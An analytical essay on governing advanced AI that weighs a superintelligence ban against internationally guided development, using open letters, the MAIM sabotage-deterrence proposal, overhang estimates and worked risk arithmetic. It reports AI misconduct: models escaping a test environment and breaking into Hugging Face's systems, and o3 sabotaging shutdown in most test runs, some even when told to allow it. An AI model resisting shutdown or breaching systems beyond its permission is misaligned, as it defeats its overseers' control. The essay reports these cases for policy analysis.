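On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. One copy of the statement's website shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

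Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the first signatories. Five Nobel laureates were also among them, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. In the institute's own polling, 64 percent agreed with the demand and 5 percent supported the status quo, as the blogger thezvi reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

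The statement is short enough that people as different as a duke and a populist could both sign it, but it omits most of what negotiators would need. It gives no definition that inspectors could apply and does not explain who would enforce the prohibition or measure public support. The prohibition is in principle a delay, since it would end once two conditions were met, but a few determined sceptics could make it permanent by denying that a consensus existed.

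In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published the second statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked "that the U.S. government support an international effort" to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

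The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. An early copy lists 1,171 people, and the software developer Simon Willison gives a later figure of 1,324. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. By the end of the first day, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed, according to a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The share was much larger among the most senior researchers.

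The employees described in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wanted to be able to slow down later, under rules that would bind every company at once. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause". Outside experts told Nolan that the companies wanted a government to verify that their rivals were slowing down too.

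Drexler's claim about researchers fits this episode well. One OpenAI employee who signed the letter called it the first of its kind that seemed reasonable and added that he was "not in favor of stopping", so he would presumably have refused to sign a call for a ban. Because the letter asked for tools instead, he could sign it alongside Micah Carroll, another OpenAI signatory, who wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

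The signatories reached agreement through ambiguous wording. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" a danger that many experts consider a threat to civilisation. He objected that a reader could take "emerging risks" to mean today's security breaches, while some signatories meant human extinction. thezvi thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and worth it. The ambiguity may cause problems later, because people who agree to build a brake may disagree completely about when to use it.

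Nine months after the superintelligence statement called for a ban, leading researchers were asking for a way to slow AI development, so the earlier call did not prevent the later one. The statement may have made their request look moderate, but the break-in at Hugging Face is a more obvious cause of the request.

### What officials have done

In September 2026, President Trump rejected an AI slowdown two days after Amodei published his proposal for one. Trump told journalists that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA.

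His administration instead reached a voluntary accord with six large technology companies on 29 September. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as covering internal and external reviews of the technology. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to dates for some of the steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of these steps limits how fast the companies advance. Auditors could eventually help verify a slower pace, but for now the accord looks like the easy concession that officials can be expected to prefer.

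The administration's argument is about China. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House task force on AI, said in October that slowing down would not stop other countries from advancing, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. This is a good objection to an American slowdown, but the employees had asked for an international effort. The talks with China that began in September are the nearest official response to that request so far.

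Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that, under their bills, developers could not train or modify a system above 10²⁵ operations until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Both bills are in committee. The pause would end once officials met its conditions, so it is closer to a selective delay, whereas the ban on superintelligence is meant to last. An American law would not bind developers in China, so Drexler's warning about local suppression applies directly.

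Public opinion favours much stricter limits on AI than current policy imposes. Nearly eight in ten Americans want the development of powerful AI slowed or halted, and more than nine in ten want guardrails, according to the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s untenable strategy for AI*. Townhall's opinion article *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) cites a September poll in which a majority, including most Trump voters, favoured an immediate halt to superintelligence. The nuclear freeze had comparable support in 1982 and still failed in the Senate. Many people who want a halt to AI might also change their minds if they thought the other side would cheat, as happened with the freeze.

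Politicians can ignore support in a poll unless people vote on the issue. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that American communities voted on about 45 measures concerning data centres in the November 2026 midterm elections and passed about 33 that restricted them. These voters were mostly worried about electricity bills and noise, so they gave officials a reason to move data centres or make companies pay for power, neither of which would make AI safer.

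Opponents of regulation also apply pressure, in a more concentrated form. The Hindustan Times names the investor David Sacks, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg among those whose views prevailed with Trump. Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed with the call for a slower pace, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave large sums to a political group that seeks to weaken state regulation.

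Chatham House, a British research institute, expects serious governance of AI to come only in response to a crisis, once doing nothing would hurt politicians more than coordinating. The Hugging Face incident was a small test of this prediction. Within three months, the United States had a voluntary domestic accord and an incident-reporting channel with China, but no binding limits. A larger crisis might produce more, but governments would be negotiating in a hurry, with little time to work out how to verify compliance.

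### Coercive cooperation

Governments can also press one another. Drexler's May 2025 essay *Coercive Cooperation* discusses using pressure to bring a rival into an arrangement that benefits both. Whereas ordinary coercion extracts a concession, this kind targets whatever prevents the rival from acting in its own interest, such as ignorance of the options, military institutions organised around winning, or fear that any conciliatory gesture will be exploited.

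In his numerical illustration, each state gets 95 if both cooperate on defence. If one achieves domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both pursue domination, each faces a gamble between roughly those extremes. He argues that informed states confident of each other would choose cooperation, but that states do not seriously consider it because they assume a stable defence is impossible.

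Taken literally, these payoffs do not quite support Drexler. A state certain that its rival would cooperate would still gain 5 more by secretly seeking domination, so confidence alone is not enough to make it cooperate. Suppose that the rival detects the attempt in time with probability d and starts racing too, and that the race is an even gamble worth 0 on average. Seeking domination is then worth 100(1 − d), which is less than the 95 from cooperation if d is above 5 percent, so very modest verification would be enough. But Drexler concedes in a footnote that the small difference in payoffs may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary". If victory were worth 200, the chance of detection would have to be above 70 percent.

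The pressure would come mostly from the situation, because an uncontrolled arms race endangers both sides and the danger grows as development speeds up. Drexler draws on Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In Schelling's terms, a threat commits a state to do something it would otherwise prefer not to do, such as starting a nuclear war over an ally, so the other side may reasonably doubt it. In a warning, a state says what will happen anyway. A country that promises to defend its own territory needs no special commitment, because everyone expects it to do so.

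In Drexler's proposal, one state would publish analyses showing that joint defences were feasible, offer to build them, and warn its rival that continued racing might destroy both countries. Some of the rival's officials would already agree and could use the analyses in their own arguments. Armaments companies and intelligence agencies would get new work on defence and verification, so they would have less reason to resist than under a treaty that only stopped the arms race.

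NATO's policy in the 1980s is a rough precedent for using pressure to reach an agreement. In 1979 the alliance announced that it would deploy 572 missiles in Europe, while offering talks to limit such missiles on both sides. The eventual treaty left both sides safer. But it took eight years, and in 1983 the Soviet delegation walked out and some Soviet officials feared a surprise attack. There may be less time to reach an agreement between rival AI programmes, and applying pressure faster could cause more fear.

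Drexler's argument is weakest in how it interprets a rival's refusal to cooperate. He writes that if a rival understands that mutual security is feasible and still rejects it, the refusal signals possible hostile intent, and stronger military preparations would be a natural response. But a government might refuse for other reasons, such as distrust of analysis produced by the other side's AI. American officials similarly misread Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors. The rival would also see the new preparations before it saw any benefit from cooperation, and might conclude that the offer had been a pretext.

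### Threatening to sabotage a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a harsher form of pressure. The March 2025 paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. They expect a state to sabotage any rival AI project that seems about to give its owner a decisive advantage. The state might begin with espionage and cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then disrupt the supply of chips, and finally bomb data centres. If every major power could do this, none could safely race for dominance. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

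Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make this arrangement more stable by telling one another in advance how they would escalate, keeping data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection. States might eventually share switches that could turn off a dangerous project. Deterrence could lead to a guidance agreement, since a government that expects sabotage has a reason to accept a common pace.

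A state's announcement that it will strike a rival's project is a warning if the state would prefer to strike when the time came, and a threat if it would prefer not to. Suppose that domination by the rival would be a loss of 100 to the state, and that a strike would bring a loss of 30 from retaliation and the risk of war but has an 80 percent chance of stopping the project. If the project will otherwise succeed with probability p, the expected loss is 100p from waiting and 30 + 20p from striking, so striking is better only if p is above 37.5 percent. If the rival spreads its work among hidden sites, so that a strike has only a 40 percent chance of success, p has to be above 75 percent, and the state may not be that sure until it is too late to stop the project.

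Critics have concentrated on this problem. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND pointed out that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM would require a state to strike first, against a nuclear power, on uncertain evidence about a computer program. David Abecassis, who later worked on the draft agreement on superintelligence, argued that the proposed threshold for intervention, AI systems rapidly improving themselves, is hard to observe and might be crossed too quickly for anyone to respond, so deterrence would need an earlier and more visible threshold. Hendrycks has replied that deterrence does not require a precise threshold, since a government unsure when its rival would act has reason to be careful. That uncertainty could also lead a state to strike a harmless project or mistake a power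 failure for an attack.

MAIM is also meant mainly to prevent domination by one country. Rivals that deterred each other from getting ahead could still advance together and build something that neither could control. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, VOA reports. If both governments believed this, they would have a reason to stop short of superintelligence even if no one was willing to bomb a data centre.

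The threat of sabotage also makes verification harder, because a government that declares its data centres gives its rivals a list of targets. Under MAIM, a government would have good reason to bury its data centres, scatter them or keep some secret, which would make both sabotage and an agreement on training compute harder to carry out.

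## Effects on safety when agreements hold or fail

An agreement that states can easily reach may do little to reduce the danger, and a ban that will probably fail may still be the better choice. The 1963 test ban was feasible partly because it let both superpowers keep improving their weapons. A ban on superintelligence has a much smaller chance of holding, but it might prevent far greater harm. Comparing a ban with guidance requires estimating how likely each is to hold and how much danger would remain if it held or failed.

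Some invented figures show how these estimates fit together. Suppose a ban on some technology leaves a 5 percent risk of catastrophe if states keep it and 30 percent if they break it. Guidance leaves 16 percent overall, which already allows for the chance that it fails. If the ban has a probability p of holding, its risk is 5p + 30(1 − p). This is below 16 if

p > (30 − 16)/(30 − 5) = 0.56.

With these figures, attempting a ban is safer than attempting guidance only if the ban has more than a 56 percent chance of holding. If guidance carried a 24 percent risk, the ban would need only a 24 percent chance of holding. A ban with a 30 percent chance of holding would then be safer, with a risk of 22.5 percent, even though it would probably fail. Drexler's doubts about whether bans can work therefore favour guidance only if bans have very little chance of holding or do great harm when they fail,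 both of which he believed.

### When a ban holds

If every state kept a ban, people would have more time to prepare for the forbidden capability. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a moratorium on advanced AI during which people could still use specialised systems in biology and medicine. The list of permitted work might include defensive technology and would grow as people understood AI better.

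Drexler warned that threats would emerge in a world that had prevented open work on active shields. Permitting defensive work would partly answer this warning. The warning is hard to answer for replicators, because engineers would have to build something like a replicator to test a shield against it. Defenders against AI can do more without the forbidden capability, such as repairing software, stockpiling masks and studying existing models, but they could not test a method of controlling superintelligence on an actual superintelligence.

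Nobody knows how much safer a given delay would make AI. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown. In the paper's illustrative scenario, people have a 75 percent chance of irreversibly losing control of AI if developers advance at full speed. A year's pause for safety research would cut the danger from every later model by about 64 percent, lowering the overall chance of losing control to about 40 percent. If the research were only a quarter as productive, the overall chance would be about 66 percent.

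A ban that held would also block any protection the technology could have provided. Suppose advanced AI could have prevented other disasters that have a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year. Over a fifty-year ban, people would face about a 5 percent risk that AI might have removed. Officials would probably give such losses too little weight. Drexler observed that regulators draw more criticism when a new drug kills one person than when the lack of one kills a thousand.

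Nuclear power may be an example of such a loss. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) reports that nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from 15.5 percent in 1996 to 8.6 percent in 2022, partly because politicians overreacted to a few accidents. About 12,300 nuclear warheads still exist.

### When a ban ends

A temporary ban may lead to a sudden jump in AI capability when it ends. Chips would keep improving and accumulating during the ban, so developers could then train models with far more compute than before. AI researchers call this a hardware overhang. Opponents of a pause fear such a jump because gradual progress gives people time to find faults in one generation of models before the next arrives.

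Gan's scenario can be used to estimate the size of such a jump. It covers the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing the best human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. Compute quadruples each year, which doubles the speed of research. If compute kept growing through a pause of n years and developers then advanced at full speed, the same equations imply that this period would take

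12 log₂(1 + 1.83/2ⁿ) months.

| Length of pause | Time for the same advance at full speed | Share of compute needed to take 18 months instead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 50% |
| 1 year | 11 months | 12.5% |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 3.1% |
| 3 years | 3.6 months | 0.8% |
| 5 years | 1 month | 0.05% |

After a five-year pause, developers could make an advance in one month that would otherwise have taken a year and a half. But they could instead advance at the old speed with a tiny share of their chips and use most of the rest for safety research. Gan calculates that a lab that first worked only on safety, and then followed the original path this way, would face a risk of 8 percent instead of 75 percent. This holds even if safety research is somewhat less productive than the scenario assumes.

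Whether the stored chips cause a jump depends on how the ban ends. If it collapses during a crisis, everyone has a reason to use every chip at once. If the parties end it on agreed terms, they can keep a limit on pace. They could also avoid much of the problem by limiting chip production during the ban.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for such jumps in the history of other technologies and found none. A commenter on another copy of the piece, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, considers the navies that treaties limited between the world wars. Their total tonnage seems to show a jump for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers.

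*Against "argument from overhang risk"* suggests that the jump after a pause would be small, because a pause would slow several inputs at once, including the flow of people into the field, and developers would still be short of some of them when they restarted. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that progress normally feeds on itself, so an industry that has stopped may never return to its old path. Both arguments are stronger for a ban that shrinks the industry. The draft agreement on superintelligence might not do so, because it would let companies keep selling access to existing models, and they might therefore keep buying chips.

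People also disagree about how harmful a jump would be. AI Impacts asks how much safer two years of gradual progress would be than two years of no progress followed by the same gains all at once. The answer depends partly on how much stronger AI models help safety research, and on whether gradual progress gives governments time to respond. In Gan's model, some of the danger comes from each month that people use a powerful AI model, and the rest from each gain in capability, regardless of its speed. A quick advance would shorten the period of use, but it would also leave less time for safety research. If speed itself makes each gain more dangerous, Gan's model understates the harm of a jump.

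### When only some states stop

Drexler warned that if only the cautious stopped, a more repressive state would take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. They say another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere.

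A country that slows down alone can also make the world less safe, even if its own AI becomes safer. Gan tested this with a cap on the risk that the leading country's developers may take each month, and with a rule that they use only older models for their research. Both rules lowered the chance that the leader would cause a catastrophe but raised the global chance of one. They slowed the leader mainly in the late stages, when its rival could catch up at a dangerous level of capability.

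The danger of a reckless state taking the lead depends on whether anyone can control the technology. Drexler was thinking of tools that obey their owner, so the reckless state would rule the others. If nobody can control superintelligence, the state that builds it first will not rule anyone. The states that stopped would then lose less by falling behind, but stopping would do little to protect them, since the catastrophe would reach them anyway.

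A ban that some party secretly breaks may still do some good. A secret project would have fewer chips and experts than an open one, and it could not copy from published research. Suppose an open race would produce a dangerous system in 5 years and a defence in 8. If a secret project under a ban needed 15 years, and permitted defensive work took 12, the defence would arrive first. The dangerous system would arrive first, as Drexler warned, if the ban had also stopped the defensive work, or if AI had made secret research so easy that the project needed only a few years.

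A ban could also fail without anyone cheating. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project is building superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. A government that wrongly believed the first risk was greater would start the race the ban was meant to prevent, and both sides would enter it with any chips they had accumulated.

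### Enforcing a ban by war or surveillance

Scher and colleagues propose something more limited than the conquest Drexler thought suppression by force would require. Members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but could escalate to other ways of disrupting a dangerous project. Enforcement could still lead to war, and any estimate of how safe a successful ban would be should include that risk. Suppose a ban has a 20 percent chance of leading to an attack on a nuclear power, and such an attack has a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. In the invented example, this raises the risk under a kept ban from 5 to 7 percent, and the ban would need a 61 percent chance of holding instead of 56 percent.

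Surveillance is the other danger of enforcement. In a reply to the essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, a critic argues that strict control of a dangerous technology does not always lead to tyranny, since governments mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a global dictatorship. But AI inspectors, unlike nuclear inspectors, might have to search homes and offices once ordinary computers can train dangerous models, so a ban that is tolerable at first could become oppressive.

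Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse some of their measures, such as tracking researchers, and they suggest keeping powers narrow and sharing control internationally. They think the present course is much more likely than their proposal to lead to authoritarian rule, because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. This comparison assumes that people could control a superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues doubt. Weaker AI could still help a government watch its citizens, and a halt that kept existing models in use would not prevent that.

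Better technology might make surveillance less dangerous. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) points out that monitoring has helped people prevent fires, nuclear accidents and plane crashes, but also gives those who do it power over everyone else. He favours structured transparency, in which the technology limits what the people monitoring can see. For example, encryption can let software check a DNA order without revealing it. Nielsen does not think anyone yet knows how to build a whole safety system on such methods.

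### When guidance fails

The parties to a guidance agreement could follow every rule and still suffer a disaster, because experts can misjudge what is safe. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield 6 megatons. As Nielsen recounts, it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would stay inert. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. A developer could similarly build a system that passes every test in an agreement but is far more dangerous than the tests indicated.

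A safeguard can also fail after a model has passed inspection. The developers of Evo 2, an openly available AI model of DNA, left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. Nielsen thinks further training could easily undo this protection. He also describes an experiment in which a team led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt retrained an open language model, for only a few hundred dollars, to be far more helpful in producing pandemic germs.

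Nielsen argues that any deep understanding of nature can do harm as well as good, so safety depends mostly on defences outside the AI system. Societies use fire-resistant materials, building codes and alarms to prevent fires, rather than making matches safe, and by 2014 the United States was spending over $300 billion a year on fire safety. Such defences take a long time to build, so an agreement that let developers proceed as soon as their model behaved well could let them do so before the defences were in place.

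Guidance may also make a race look respectable. A company that meets an official standard can tell voters and investors that its work is safe, and a government that has agreed to limit the pace may feel less pressure to ask whether the work should continue. Guidance is worth this risk only if it delays the most dangerous steps or improves the defences against them.

Sharing technology can also be risky. Atoms for Peace, an American programme that President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, gave states nuclear materials and training for peaceful uses. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that some of the technology and people trained under the programme ended up in weapons programmes. Their example supports Drexler's wish to share no more technology than cooperation and verification require. But Eisenhower's proposal also led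 to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors have made it harder to build bombs in secret. The programme may have both helped and hindered the spread of nuclear weapons.

### The case for a halt

The strongest argument for a ban is that regulators trying to guide AI development would have no safe path to choose. Scher and colleagues point out that engineers do not write an AI system's goals. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them what goals the system has or give it specific ones. Current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Developers also cannot predict a model's abilities or recover from a superintelligence that escapes control, so a regulator would have to approve each step without knowing which one would be fatal.

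Scher and colleagues accept that bans are usually a poor way to deal with dangerous technologies, but argue that superintelligence is an exception. They consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more if AI surpassed humans at every task.

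They also doubt that early AI systems could solve the problem for people. A system weak enough to be safe may be unable to do the research, and building a more capable one brings back the danger the research is meant to remove. Five years might help a great deal, but they want an agreement that could last for decades in case the problem is very hard.

This is a strong argument against building superintelligence now, but a weaker one against every step short of it. Plan A would also forbid superintelligence until researchers knew how to make it safe, but it would allow models that are more capable than today's but fall short of that level. Its supporters would have to show that they could recognise where to stop, while advocates of a halt would have to show that researchers could learn enough from existing models. If safety research needs stronger models, researchers might learn little during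 a halt.

Drexler was more hopeful that people could control advanced AI. He reasoned that because institutions can restrain other institutions, AI systems could probably control other AI systems. However, institutions consist of people with roughly equal abilities, so their success is little evidence of whether weaker systems could restrain a much more capable one.

A 10 percent risk of extinction does not by itself justify attempting a ban, because a failed ban could increase the risk. Suppose an attempted ban has an even chance of holding, and that the risk would be 2 percent if it held and 25 percent if it failed. The attempt would then carry a 13.5 percent risk, which is higher than the original 10 percent. Advocates of a ban have to show that failure would be less harmful than this example assumes, or that the ban would probably hold.

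### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg think any AI treaty with China would make the United States less safe. They expect China to cheat, while American courts and officials would make American companies obey. China is behind in advanced models and chips, so a slowdown that bound only its rivals would help it catch up. Dodge and Hochberg therefore want the United States to advance as quickly as possible while denying its adversaries chips, equipment and expertise.

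Dodge and Hochberg give historical reasons for this view. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act. Dodge and Hochberg also argue that Cold War treaties stopped the United States from learning about the weapons they limited, while a government willing to cheat could continue. This is a more specific version of Drexler's warning about defensive work, since a country that keeps its promise may not understand the weapon it later has to face.

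They argue that inspection is nearly impossible for AI, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no change in the equipment. (They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section that contains this argument, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them.) This is a good objection to a treaty on how people use AI, but a weaker one to a limit on training, because training needs large numbers of chips.

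Their own policy also depends on controlling chips. They cite Singapore's prosecution of three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. They still think strict controls could preserve the American advantage for up to ten years. A government able to track chips that well would have many of the records needed for a treaty. Inspectors would also need access to data centres inside China, which export controls do not require.

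A longer version of the article also criticises rules that make developers prevent misuse. Dodge and Hochberg report that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its latest models as subject to export controls, and the company withdrew them from public release. The apparent reason was that researchers at Amazon had found ways around the safeguards. Dodge and Hochberg think no leading model could meet a standard that these models failed in this way. If they are right, a guidance agreement with that standard would in practice ban the public release of every leading model.

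Ferguson had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion a month before the first version of their article. He thinks an unrestrained American lead might frighten China into acting early to take control of Taiwan, whose factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips. China might not even need to invade, since it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenge the United States to resist. He recommends an arms control agreement that would stop the most capable models from spreading to other countries. He argues that China's leaders have a reason to negotiate now because they are behind and vulnerable. The Soviet Union was unwilling to discuss limits until it had caught up.

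Ferguson's account of what China's leaders might do is conjecture, and a country that is behind has a reason both to sign an agreement and to cheat on it. But he identifies a risk that Dodge and Hochberg hardly consider: a rival may attack while it still can. A treaty would also constrain the United States less than they suggest, since the United States could leave if it found out in time that China was cheating.

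Dodge and Hochberg's own evidence suggests that AI itself may be a danger. They describe tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even after being told to allow the shutdown. They conclude that AI systems are developing, in lay terms, "a mind of their own". Moving quickly may help if the main danger is a Chinese victory, but it leaves less time to learn how to control AI systems, which matters more if the main danger is that their owners cannot control them.

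### Which disagreement matters most

Much of this argument depends on how dangerous guidance is. In the invented example, attempting a ban was the safer choice only if the ban had at least a 56 percent chance of holding. The table shows how that threshold changes if one of the three risks is halved or doubled.

| Risk that changes | If it is half as large | If it is twice as large |
|---|---|---|
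| 5% if states keep the ban | 51% | 70% |
| 30% if states break the ban | The ban is always safer | 80% |
| 16% under guidance | 88% | The ban is always safer |

The risk under guidance always has the greatest effect per percentage point. Raising it from 16 to 17 percent lowers the required chance that a ban will hold by 4 points. Adding a point to the risk under a kept ban raises the required chance by about 2.3 points, and adding a point to the risk under a broken ban raises it by about 1.7. Scher and colleagues think guiding AI toward superintelligence offers little safety, so they can reasonably support a ban that is unlikely to hold. Dodge and Hochberg think a ban with China has essentially no chance, so even a very high risk under guidance would not persuade them to support one.

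Whether attempting a ban is safer than guidance can depend on the risk that remains if the ban is only temporary. Suppose a ban has a 40 percent chance of lasting, a 30 percent chance of ending after some years, and a 30 percent chance of failing through cheating. If a temporary ban leaves a 14 percent risk, attempting the ban carries an overall risk of 15.2 percent, slightly below the 16 percent for guidance. If stored progress raises the risk after a temporary ban to 25 percent, the overall risk rises to 18.5 percent and guidance is safer. People who agree on every other figure could therefore seek different agreements because they disagree about the effect of stored progress.

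Guidance may also fail for the same reasons as a ban. Its 16 percent risk could consist of 10 percent if the parties keep the agreement and 28 percent if they break it, with a two-thirds chance that they keep it. Now suppose that both kinds of agreement rely on the same inspections and are equally likely to hold, with probability q. The ban is safer if

5q + 30(1 − q) < 10q + 28(1 − q),

which is true whenever q is above 2/7, or about 29 percent. Drexler's doubts about inspection favour guidance much less in this case, because poor inspection would undermine both.
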